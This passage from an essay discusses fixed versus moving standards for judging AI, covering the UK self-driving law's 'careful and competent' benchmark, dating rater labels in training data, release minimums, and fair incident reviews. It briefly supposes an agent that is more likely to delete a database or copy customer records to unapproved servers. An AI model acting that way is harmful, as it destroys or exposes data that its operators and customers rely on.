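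Much of this disagreement disappears if the standard changes only on announced dates. The British Act allows something similar. The transport secretary can revise the principles, and a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament objects. Each revision must still aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent drivers. The government can therefore raise the standard as machines improve, but can't lower it below that minimum without changing the Act.

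Even this minimum could change. "Careful and competent" describes human driving, which could improve as more cars warn their drivers about hazards. Courts might also come to expect more care from people who have such help. The standard for machines would then rise without any change in its wording.

### Which standard suits which decision

Whether to use a fixed or a moving standard depends on how the verdict will be used. Human judgments used in training should usually reflect what people want now, because the developer is building the next model, not comparing it with an old one. Relative choices are the safest kind to collect, since they depend less on how high the rater's standard is. Labels such as "acceptable" depend more on that standard, so they need a date.

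Suppose a rater accepts any answer with a quality score of at least 60 in 2023, but requires at least 65 in 2024. The rater would accept an answer scoring 61 in 2023 and reject one scoring 64 in 2024. An algorithm that pools the labels without their dates will learn that the worse answer is better. The developer can avoid this by using only recent labels or by correcting the older ones with saved reference answers. Rules that should not change with public taste, such as a ban on copying customer records to unapproved servers, need a fixed standard even in training.

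A company should set a fixed minimum for release before it tests a new model. Otherwise, a team under pressure to launch can find a comparison that makes the results look good. The company should also compare the new model with the one its customers are using, on the same saved tasks. If the old model usually scores 75 and the new one 85, refusing to release the new one because a competitor's scores 95 would leave customers with the old model.

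That argument applies only to a model that meets the minimum. A new agent may do better work on average and still be more likely to delete a database, and a higher average doesn't make up for failing a safety requirement. Current user ratings can help the company decide what to improve next, but they are a poor basis for the minimum, because the same model would count as safe enough in one year and too dangerous in another.

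For incident reviews, the fairest standard is the one that applied when the AI acted. A reviewer who judged last year's action by today's standard would blame the agent for lacking abilities that nobody had yet built. Before she reads how the incident ended, the reviewer should write down what sort of person or system she is comparing the AI with, and when that person or system takes over. She can separately use the newest standard to decide what the company should require in future.

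A later standard can still reveal a mistake, though not necessarily the agent's. Suppose the company is still using its old database agent a year after better ones became available. The old agent's usual work is worth 75, the newest agent's is worth 85, and the old agent has just completed a migration worth 70. That is 15 points less than the company could have expected from the newest agent. Five of those points come from the old agent doing worse than usual, and the other ten from the company's decision to keep using it.
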